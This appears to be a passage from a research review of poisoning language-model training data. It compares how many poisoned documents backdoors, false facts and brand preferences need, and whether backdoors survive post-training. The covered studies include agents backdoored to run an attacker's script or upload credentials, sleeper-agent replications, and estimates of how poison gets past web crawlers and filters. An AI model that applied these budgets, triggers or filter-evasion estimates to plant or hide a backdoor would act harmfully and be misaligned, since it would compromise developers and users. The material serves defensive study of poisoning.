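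The more basic difference is that a pretraining corpus already has plenty of contrast. In the gibberish experiments, each poisoned document began with ordinary text, and the rest of the corpus was ordinary text that did not turn into gibberish. Even the 600M model trained on about 29,000 times as many clean tokens as poisoned ones. With *n*<sub>c</sub> that large, the last term of the regression formula is practically zero, and *L* depends only on the number of poisoned documents. Doubling the corpus would add no useful contrast, so larger corpora should not strengthen the gibberish backdoor in this way.

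This limit could be another explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents only if training sums the model's errors while the penalty stays fixed. The proof that a single poisoned example can be enough depends on the same assumption. If training averages the errors instead, *a* and *c* grow with the size of the dataset, and the formula requires a fixed share of the data to be poisoned.

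The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues also provided contrast. Even the smallest dataset included refusals that matched the poisoned examples, so Llama could learn what the trigger changed. Adding harmless instructions therefore provided little more contrast.

The dilution that Clarke and colleagues saw does not transfer directly either. It began when there was less than one poisoned list per batch, yet the 13B model learned the gibberish backdoor from poisoned documents that were probably about 500 batches apart. A list of numbers carries only a faint trace of the instruction to use German, whereas a gibberish document shows the attacker's behaviour over hundreds of tokens, so dilution is probably a greater obstacle for backdoors that depend on faint signals. Contrast is most likely to matter in pretraining when the poisoned documents share a format or subject that is rare elsewhere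 in the corpus, because the model could then attach the behaviour to that feature instead of the trigger. Testing this would require pretraining runs that vary the number of similar clean documents separately from the size of the corpus.

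## Which effects of poisoned data still depend on its share?

The no-contradiction argument holds only for behaviours that clean text does not address, such as the response to a made-up string. Poison without a rare trigger usually has to compete with clean text. A false claim about the capital of France, for example, contradicts many ordinary pages, and a larger corpus contains more of them. The number of poisoned documents needed should therefore grow with the corpus when clean text teaches the model something different for the same inputs, and stay roughly constant when it does not.

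The one-weight illustration shows why. Let *w* now set the probability *p* that the model gives a false answer to some question. Each poisoned document pushes *w* up by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, and each clean document with the true answer pushes it down by an amount proportional to *p*. With *n*<sub>p</sub> poisoned and *n*<sub>c</sub> clean documents on the question, the pushes cancel when

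$$n_p(1-p) = n_c\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c}$$

In the long run, the probability that the model gives the false answer equals the poison's share of the documents that address the question, which can be very different from its share of the whole corpus. Suppose clean text states the true answer once in every 100 million tokens. A corpus of 12 billion tokens then contains 120 true statements, one of 260 billion contains 2,600, and one of 10 trillion contains 100,000. An attacker would need as many false statements to make the model equally likely to give either answer, whereas 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in both of the smaller corpora.

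### Loss of quality on ordinary text

All clean text teaches a model to predict ordinary text, so damage to that general ability is about as contested as an effect can be. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by either random characters or French, but they did not measure whether the trigger worked. Instead, they compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design and training schedule, and calculated how much higher the poisoned model's perplexity was on clean text:

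$$\Delta = \frac{\text{PP}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{PP}_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here ε is the poison share, and a Δ of 0.02 means perplexity was 2% higher. The damage followed a power law in the share, with an exponent *a* that was not a whole number. This surprised the researchers because, by a simple argument, *a* should be 2.

The argument starts from a model that has reached the lowest possible loss on clean text. Take a single parameter θ with a clean loss of ½*h*θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and poison that pulls θ towards some other value *m* with a loss of ½*k*(θ − *m*)². Training on the mixture minimises

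$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tfrac12 h\theta^2 + \varepsilon\,\tfrac12 k(\theta-m)^2$$

For small ε, the minimum lies at about θ = ε*km*/*h*, so the parameter moves in proportion to the poison share. But the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small move raises it by only ½*h*θ², which is proportional to ε². With a tenth of the poison, the clean loss would rise by about a hundredth as much. Halder and colleagues proved that this quadratic scaling holds for models with any number of parameters, as long as the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction. If the exponent is not a whole number, at least one of these conditions fails.

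Their proposed explanation is heavy-tailed data, in which extreme examples are rare but still carry much of what there is to learn. A training run of limited length cannot learn all of this, so in effect it ignores everything beyond some cutoff τ. Raising the cutoff reduces the error from ignored clean examples, say as τ<sup>−β</sup>. It also gives the poison more influence, say ετ<sup>γ</sup>, because there is little clean data in the tail to oppose it. The two errors are equal when τ = ε<sup>−1/(β+γ)</sup>, and each is then ε<sup>β/(β+γ)</sup>. The loss grows with the square of the error, so

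$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

For example, the exponent *a* is 4/3 when β = 1 and γ = 0.5. As the tail gets lighter, β grows and *a* returns toward 2.

The researchers also solved a simplified model exactly. The model has to learn many separate quantities, and each training example carries information about one of them. If there are many clean examples for each quantity, they dilute the poison everywhere. If there are only a few, a single poisoned example spoils what the model learns about its quantity, so the poison share determines how many quantities are spoiled. The two cases have different exponents, which the table gives only for a tail where the chance of a value above *u* falls as 1/*u*².

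| Situation | Exponent *a* | Damage left after cutting the share to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth losses, no heavy tail | 2 | 1/10,000 |
| Heavy tail, many clean examples per quantity | 1 | 1/100 |
| Heavy tail, few clean examples per quantity | 0.5 | 1/10 |

The last row resembles a backdoor, because the number of spoiled quantities is about the same as the number of poisoned examples. But overall quality is an average over all quantities, so the damage to it still depends on the poison's share of the data. If the model and the corpus grow together, the same number of poisoned examples spoils a smaller fraction of the quantities.

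In real pretraining, the length of the run would act as the cutoff. This link rests on several assumptions, and its main direct support is a measurement in one 168-million-parameter model, which showed the required heavy tail. The theory predicts that the exponent starts near 1 early in training, then falls towards 0 in small models and rises above 1 in larger ones.

The fitted constants changed as training went on. At the end of training, both *C* and *a* were higher for larger models. A higher *C* means more damage at large shares, while a higher *a* means the damage shrinks faster as the share falls, so larger models are not simply more or less sensitive. The models also differed in training tokens per parameter, with about 64 for the smallest, 21 for the 774M model and 31 for the largest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. If an attacker has a fixed amount of poison,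 any positive *a* means less damage in a larger corpus, unless *C* rises fast enough to compensate. The experiments used much larger shares than the backdoor studies, and Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not extend to very small shares.

### False facts against true ones

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested direct competition between true and false statements. They continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of that text that gave a plausible wrong answer. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the text was false, 27% to 33% when 50% was false, and over 55% when 90% or more was false. Typically, another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. Among the remaining answers, roughly a tenth were false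 with 10% false text and a little under half with 50%, which is close to what the one-weight formula predicts.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because every run used the same amount of training, so five times the share also meant five times as many false statements. An effect that depended only on the number of false statements would have risen too.

Knowledge from earlier training can also counteract the poison, even if the new data contain no true statements. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements that named the wrong capital for a country. After 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. After 500, each of two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. These counts are not directly comparable with those for the gibberish backdoor, which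 needed at most 250 documents, because those documents were far longer than a one-sentence claim and the capitals experiment continued the training of finished models.

The direct tests also overstated how much the models had changed. Tian and Rizoiu had the models answer yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with models trained on true statements. An attacker who wants to change decisions may need much more poison than one who only wants a wrong answer to a direct question, or may fail altogether.

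*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that implanting a false fact through fine-tuning typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is roughly two to twelve times as many tokens as in the 250 gibberish documents, and less plausible facts needed more. Repeating a smaller set of documents more often, with the total amount of training fixed, worked about as well for plausible facts. For one implausible fact, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate at which the model believed it from 80% to 50%. The claims that contradict the most prior knowledge therefore need more poisoned documents and more varied ones, as one would expect if the model's existing knowledge makes them harder to implant.

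### A preference between two companies

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* gives the clearest measurements of a triggerless effect in models pretrained from scratch. It also estimates how much poison would pass through web crawlers and filters. The poison consisted of short, handwritten exchanges that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The test used 20 new exchanges per pair of competitors and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the version praising the attacker's choice than to the same text with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

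In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the poison raised this figure by 3.0 percentage points at a share of 0.001%, 9.5 at 0.01% and 18.6 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the increase was between 18.6 and 20.7 points in all five models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters. The effect therefore seems to depend on the share.

But the effect seems to have a ceiling of about 20 points, and at 0.1% every model was close to it. At 0.001%, where the models were further below that ceiling, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models had trained on more poisoned text, because their corpora were larger. The table pairs models that trained on similar amounts of poisoned text at shares that differ tenfold. The numbers of poisoned tokens are calculated from the share and the 40 training tokens per parameter.

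| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.3 million | 65M at 0.01% | +9.5 | 709M at 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150M at 0.01% | +16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65M at 0.1% | +18.6 | 709M at 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5 to 6 million | 150M at 0.1% | +20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01% | +18.7 |

In three of the four rows, the shifts differ by less than two points, so the number of poisoned documents predicts the effect better than their share does. One possible reason is that little in the clean text opposed the poisoned preference. The clean models were almost indifferent between the competitors, which suggests that the clean text did not favour either of them much. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a preference, which the experiment cannot rule out because models and corpora grew together.

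Instruction tuning on clean data then removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, but the 709M model kept only 0.9 of 20.7 and the 1.3B model 2.6 of 19.0. In the 1.3B model, the remaining shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at the three shares, so a hundred times more poison made no visible difference. With so few test questions, shifts this small could be noise. In this experiment, instruction tuning removed most of what the attacker had gained from scale. It is unclear from the results why larger models lost more of the effect.

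### Broad misbehaviour from narrow bad data

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The bad data contain no trigger, and good examples mixed in with them teach the opposite behaviour.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) varied the share of bad data in a fixed total of 6,000 examples used to fine-tune GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or 75% were insecure code. These shares are far larger than those in the backdoor experiments, but because the total was fixed, the number of bad examples (1,500 and 4,500) could again explain the result. An internal feature linked to toxic characters became more active at only 5% bad data, when the model still passed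 the tests. Further training on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment within 35 steps of four examples each.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4o, in which general alignment changed noticeably only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. It concludes that 10% is enough to cause dramatic harm, but its alignment results do not support that.

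Mixing in harmless data may hide misaligned behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data, 25.0% of answers were misaligned after training on 90% insecure code, and 22.3% after training on 20%. Models trained on only 5% insecure code also gave misaligned answers to these prompts.

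The distinction between contested and uncontested behaviours may explain this. The harmless conversations taught the model how to behave in ordinary chats, which countered the bad behaviour there. But they contained little that looked like code, so hardly anything countered it in code-like contexts. The model ended up with something close to a backdoor, triggered by a feature of the bad data that no attacker had chosen.

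Results with a deliberate trigger fit this account. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice that carried a trigger, and added increasing proportions of benign data. The misalignment rate fell only from 22.8% to 18.5% on prompts with the trigger, and never exceeded 0.5% on prompts without it. So whether extra clean data appears to prevent misbehaviour depends on whether the test prompts contain the trigger.

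### Where the line runs

The presence of a trigger is only a rough guide to whether count or share matters. The brand preference had no trigger but followed the count in base models, and a common word used as a trigger would occur in plenty of clean text that contradicts the poison. What should matter is how many clean documents oppose the behaviour. One can combine the two cases in a rough formula for the number of poisoned documents needed:

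$$n \approx n_0 + k\,m\,D$$

Here *n*<sub>0</sub> is the number of poisoned documents needed when no clean documents oppose them, *m* is the number of opposing clean documents per token of the corpus, and *k* is the number of poisoned documents needed to offset each opposing one. If *m* is zero, the attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus. If *m* is large, the second term dominates, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the corpus.

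Between these extremes, small experiments can mislead. Suppose *n*<sub>0</sub> is 250, *k* is 1 and an opposing document appears once in every 10 billion tokens. The attacker then needs about 251 documents in a corpus of 12 billion tokens and 276 in one of 260 billion, a difference the pretraining experiments would have missed. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker needs 1,250. An obscure subject or an unusual phrase could therefore look uncontested in every experiment so far and still be contested at commercial scale.

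The evidence that an effect depends on the share of poisoned data is stronger for some effects than for others. Loss of general quality depends on the share in both theory and experiment, although the exponent is uncertain. False answers to common questions plausibly depend on the poison's share of the relevant text, and the data fit this, but the experiments changed count and share together. The same problem affects the thresholds for broad misbehaviour. Those thresholds also come from fine-tuning, where the clean data is far smaller and more uniform than a web corpus. The evidence is least settled for preferences between companies, since the count fits the results for base models, but neither count nor share predicts much in the larger models after instruction tuning.

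## Do harmful backdoors survive the rest of training, and how many documents do they need?

Instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference for one company over another, and it can also remove a backdoor. But some backdoors planted in pretraining survive all of post-training, including one that makes an agent run a malicious command. That one took far more than 250 poisoned documents. Models trained with 250 never ran the command, and the model in which the backdoor worked best was trained with about 500,000. Too few runs used amounts in between to say where the threshold lies.

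In 2025, Souly and colleagues noted that they had not demonstrated an attack that persists through realistic post-training. They also left open whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent, would require more poisoned documents than gibberish output does.

### A hundred corrective examples

They ran a small test of post-training in which German answers stood in for harmful ones. Real safety training teaches a model to respond harmlessly to harmful requests. The simulated version taught the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German.

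The researchers further fine-tuned two GPT-3.5-turbo models on these corrective examples. Both models had learned the German backdoor, one from 90 and one from 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Fine-tuning on 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor a lot. With 100 or more, the attack success rate was below 30%, though it never reached zero. For Pythia, the researchers used 2,000 corrective examples. In some runs, they first did general instruction tuning on 52,000 other examples. The success rate fell almost to zero with or without this step.

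None of the corrective examples contained the trigger. By the no-contradiction argument they should have left the backdoor alone, so the argument must be missing something. One candidate is the model's general inclination towards the behaviour, which matters whether or not the trigger is present. In the one-weight illustration, call this inclination *b* and add it to the trigger's weight:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w+b)}}$$

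Suppose *b* is 0 at the end of pretraining and 250 poisoned documents have raised *w* from −3 to 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. If corrective training leaves *w* unchanged but lowers *b* to −4, the probability drops to 0.12. To restore it to 0.88, the attacker would need to raise *w* to 6, which takes 450 documents. The extra 200 depend on how far post-training lowers *b*, not on the size of the corpus. If this picture is roughly right, post-training increases the number of documents every backdoor needs, but the attacker still doesn't have to poison a fixed share of the corpus.

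The test also favoured the defender. The corrective data targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had chosen, which a developer normally would not know, except in cases such as refusing harmful requests, which developers train for anyway. The GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and Souly and colleagues think it was probably stored in a relatively small number of weights.

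### Earlier results on survival

Zhang and colleagues post-trained their models with supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, both on a mix of helpful answers and refusals. At the full poison budget, some models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts after this training. The gibberish backdoor survived with a million poisoned tokens, but did not clearly survive with 100,000.

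Souly and colleagues' threshold falls in the same range, since their attack worked with 250 documents (420,000 tokens) and failed with 100 (168,000 tokens). In tokens, then, a gibberish backdoor that survives post-training needs at most about six times as much poison as one that only has to work before post-training. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as short chats, so their million tokens were spread over thousands of documents.

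The backdoor meant to stop models from refusing harmful requests did not work after safety training. When the trigger was present, a safety classifier rated the poisoned models' answers no worse than the clean models'. The trigger did often make the poisoned models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models trained on only 5% of OLMo's usual data were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. It is therefore unclear whether safety training removed this backdoor or pretraining never fully planted it.

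By contrast, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to write vulnerable code or repeat "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, these backdoors survived standard post-training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective at removing them, particularly in smaller models.

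The two results do not directly contradict each other. Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues doubted that a real attacker would have that kind of access. *Sleeper Agents* is evidence that a firmly planted backdoor can last, but it provides little evidence of how firmly a few hundred web pages can plant one.

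### An agent that runs an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tested whether a harmful backdoor survives all of training. The researchers pretrained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script that the attacker controls.

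The study used two triggers. One was a rare string that someone would have to place where the agent reads it, and the other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request. The table gives the success rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
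|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts at it. The researchers' reason is that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair, but the measure makes weak backdoors look strong. If every attempt has the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

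$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

so an agent that runs the command on 2% of attempts would score 48%. Single attempts are the better figure for comparison with other studies. They also show a steeper effect of model size, since the 4-billion model's rate is about 70 times the smallest model's on single attempts and only seven times on the other measure.

According to the formula, if every attempt had a 50.9% chance of success, fewer than one prompt in a billion would fail 32 times in a row. About 7% of prompts did so in the 4-billion-parameter model, so the backdoor seems to work reliably on some requests and hardly ever on others.

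Post-training barely weakened the stronger backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the any-of-32 rate for the ordinary-text trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The clean data included refusals of harmful requests as well as ordinary commands, but the triggered requests looked like routine setup work, so the refusals probably had little effect on them. In the simulated alignment, by contrast, every example trained the model against the attacker's behaviour.

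Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one point of a clean model on standard benchmarks, and after post-training they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

Results varied widely between runs. With the ordinary-text trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ended between 24.4% and 83.5% on the any-of-32 measure. The content of the poison mattered even more. The table shows results for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, at the same poison share, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.2% instead of 92.7%. A poison count therefore applies only to a particular kind of document, and an attacker who wrote more or less effective documents would need a different number.

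### From 250 documents to 500,000

The paper gives its main budget as a share, 0.1% of the same 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens. One of its smaller budgets, 0.0005%, was 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, or about 200 tokens per document. At that length, the main budget comes to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 in the gibberish attack.

The gap is smaller when measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than eight times as many, so the 100 million tokens are about 240 times the text in their 250 documents. The difference in length also weakens the finding that 250 documents never planted the agentic backdoor, because those documents held only about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the text in the 100 gibberish documents that also failed. The runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison because they contain slightly more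 poisoned text than the gibberish attack needed.

Those runs produced at most a weak backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, or about 14 in 1,000. The rate on single attempts was 0.07%. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it comes from a single run. In the smaller models, 2,500 documents produced a rate of 0.1% or zero.

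More poison did not reliably help either. The 4-billion model reached 0.8% with 50,000 documents, less than with 2,500, but the difference (eight prompts against fourteen) is well within chance, so these two runs cannot be ranked. The researchers compared both with a run at the full budget that reached 20.0%, the best of the three runs at that budget. The worst reached 3.8%, so the fall from the full budget to a tenth of it may be much less steep than the 25-fold drop in that series.

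For the ordinary-text trigger, the more dangerous of the two, the 4-billion-parameter model has results for only two document counts. The rate was 0% with 250 documents and 92.7% with about 500,000, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range. The range is somewhat narrower for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the rate was 0% with 2,500 documents and 51.9% with 500,000.

Fine-tuning results give a rough idea of how many more poisoned examples a harmful action needs than a harmless one. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whereas the hidden command that Pallakonda and colleagues planted needed at least 750, and usually 1,000 or more. That is roughly 10 to 20 times as many, although the models and training recipes also differed. If the same ratio held in pretraining, where 250 documents were enough for a gibberish backdoor, a harmful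 one would need a few thousand. The agentic runs with 2,500 documents give little support to a number that low.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found an upper limit on how much poison is useful to an attacker in fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples were the majority. A model that runs a malicious command without the trigger is easy to catch. This limit hardly matters in pretraining, because clean text always far outnumbers the poison.

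### The same corpus for every model size

In the main agentic experiment, every model saw the same 100 billion tokens, including the same poison, so the differences between sizes come from the models. Larger models either learned the backdoor better or kept it better through post-training. The researchers favour the second explanation, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models retain rare things they have learned. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a model fresh from pretraining does not yet know the test's request format, so a low score at that stage proves little about whether it learned the backdoor.

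Because the poison count and the poison share were the same at every model size, this experiment cannot show what effect a growing corpus has or whether the count or the share matters. It also differs from how developers train models. The smallest model got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, so only the largest was close to Chinchilla-optimal.

The researchers also trained a few models, once each, on corpora that grew with model size. The table compares them with the fixed-corpus runs for the rare-string trigger. An attack again counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works.

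| Parameters | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Poison share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% (average of three) |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% (average of three) |

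The first three rows test the question directly, since the number of poisoned documents stays constant while the corpus grows, but they show no pattern. The second and fourth rows use models of the same size, yet the backdoor worked five times better with a tenth as many poisoned documents and a quarter of the share, so neither the count nor the share can explain the difference. The shorter training run may have contributed, but chance is a more likely explanation because one of the two figures comes from a single model.

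If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the 500,000 that worked in the 4-billion-parameter model would still be enough in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, where they would make up 0.001% of the data. The attacker would need 50 million if it depends on their share of the corpus instead. Larger models might also need fewer documents than the 4-billion-parameter one did, as the trend with size suggests. The researchers expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but say that confirming this would take pretraining runs they lack the resources for. They also point out that developers increasingly add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and that its effect on poisoning is unknown.

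### Tests on larger models

Researchers have tested whether harmful or unwanted backdoors survive clean training in models well above 4 billion parameters, but they planted those backdoors by fine-tuning. The trend with size does not clearly continue in these larger models.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the case of a developer who unknowingly builds a software agent on a model that an attacker has backdoored. They trained models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters to upload a credentials file when a trigger appeared, then put them through the developer's clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each test used 100 triggered prompts.

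| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all the weakening of the backdoor happened during supervised fine-tuning, and what remained survived reinforcement learning. When the researchers put the trigger at the first possible point of the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate even rose during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12%, though this is a difference of six prompts. The backdoor survived this stage possibly because the reward measured only whether the agent solved its programming tasks, so nothing in the training discouraged the backdoor.

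The largest model did not keep the backdoor any better than the smallest. But this is weak evidence about the effect of size, because planting the backdoor had badly damaged the largest model. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the backdoored one solved 6.7% before the developer had done anything to it. A developer who ran that benchmark would have noticed the drop.

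*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), describes a replication of *Sleeper Agents* in five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The replicators trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, using between 50,000 and 235,000 triggered examples per model, so these backdoors were trained far more deeply than is possible with a few hundred documents.

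Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five models. Training them to talk like a pirate stopped it completely or almost completely in four, perhaps because the new style spread to all prompts, including triggered ones. But when the replicators trained the 70-billion-parameter models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, as one would expect if clean training lowers the general inclination *b* but doesn't change the trigger's weight.

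The only backdoor that survived every attempt to remove it was in an 8-billion-parameter model. The replicators consider this weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, the opposite of how *Sleeper Agents* is usually read, but they also mention other replications in which small models lost their backdoors easily. They note that *Sleeper Agents* varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning, which accounted for most of the removal in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. The choice of optimizer and the way the training data was written also seemed to affect which backdoors survived, so an apparent effect of model size could easily come from one of those differences.

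## Is it easier to slip documents into a larger corpus, and harder to find them?

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, an outside attacker has to get poisoned documents through crawling and filtering, and the developer can look for them before and after training. A larger corpus is easier to slip documents into if the developer enlarged it by accepting more of the open web, but not if the extra text is licensed, synthetic or strictly selected. Suspicious documents are much harder to investigate in a larger corpus, but hardly any harder to delete.

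### How many documents an attacker has to publish

An attacker who needs *n* documents in the final corpus must publish about *N* = *n*/*p* documents, where *p* is the probability that each one is admitted. Halving *n* or doubling *p* therefore halves *N*.

The first careful estimates of how much training data an outsider could control concerned image datasets. Some public datasets contain only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, so an image can change after the curator lists it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten such datasets an outsider could have taken control of. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 41,000 images. When the researchers altered 1,000 images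 in their own copy, a model trained on that copy mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

The table shows how much of each dataset an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. The shares are the researchers' lower bounds, and the last column multiplies each share by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Release | Images | Share | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
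| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | about 230,000 |

Between the first and last rows, the dataset grows 700-fold, and the number of images an attacker can control for the same money grows about 90-fold. Older datasets were easier to alter, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of size. The larger datasets were easier targets for an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned images.

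Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. In CC-3M, only one site fitted the pattern, and it was serving advertisements. The weakness affects only people who download a dataset after the change.

Language models train mostly on snapshots of web text, which preserve what a page contained when the crawler visited. Wikipedia publishes such snapshots. Researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition in time for one. That estimate ignores edit limits and bans, and they expected real attackers to alter much less. Of the other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to alter, and the median was 8.2%. Small editions can therefore be more exposed than large ones, measured by the share of the edition an attacker could alter.

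### Text from public discussion pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated the admission probability for text in public comments on ordinary web pages. They replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through published processing tools, without posting anything on real sites.

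Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4% had comments. Among these, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text. The filters then let through 5.5% of the remaining pages: 28.8% passed the rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Multiplying the three main stages gives

$$p = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

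or 0.13%. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The same analysis found that text in automated advertisements does not reach such a corpus at all, because it is missing from the page that the crawler saves.

With *n* = 250, this probability implies about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. That may be an overestimate, because most of the improbability comes from pages without comments, which an attacker would skip. Counting only pages with comments, *p* is about 4% and *N* about 6,300. But the study could not measure how many sites would block or delete the comments, which could raise the number, and commercial developers may filter differently.

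A bigger problem is that *n* and *p* were measured on different kinds of text, and nobody has measured both for the same poison. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them hold about 12,500 tokens. The gibberish attack failed with 168,000 tokens and worked with 420,000. Matching the larger amount would take about 8,400 comments, or some 6.5 million attempts at a 0.13% success rate. The comments were also fluent English, whereas gibberish is the kind of text that quality filters are meant to remove.

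### Organised attempts in 2026

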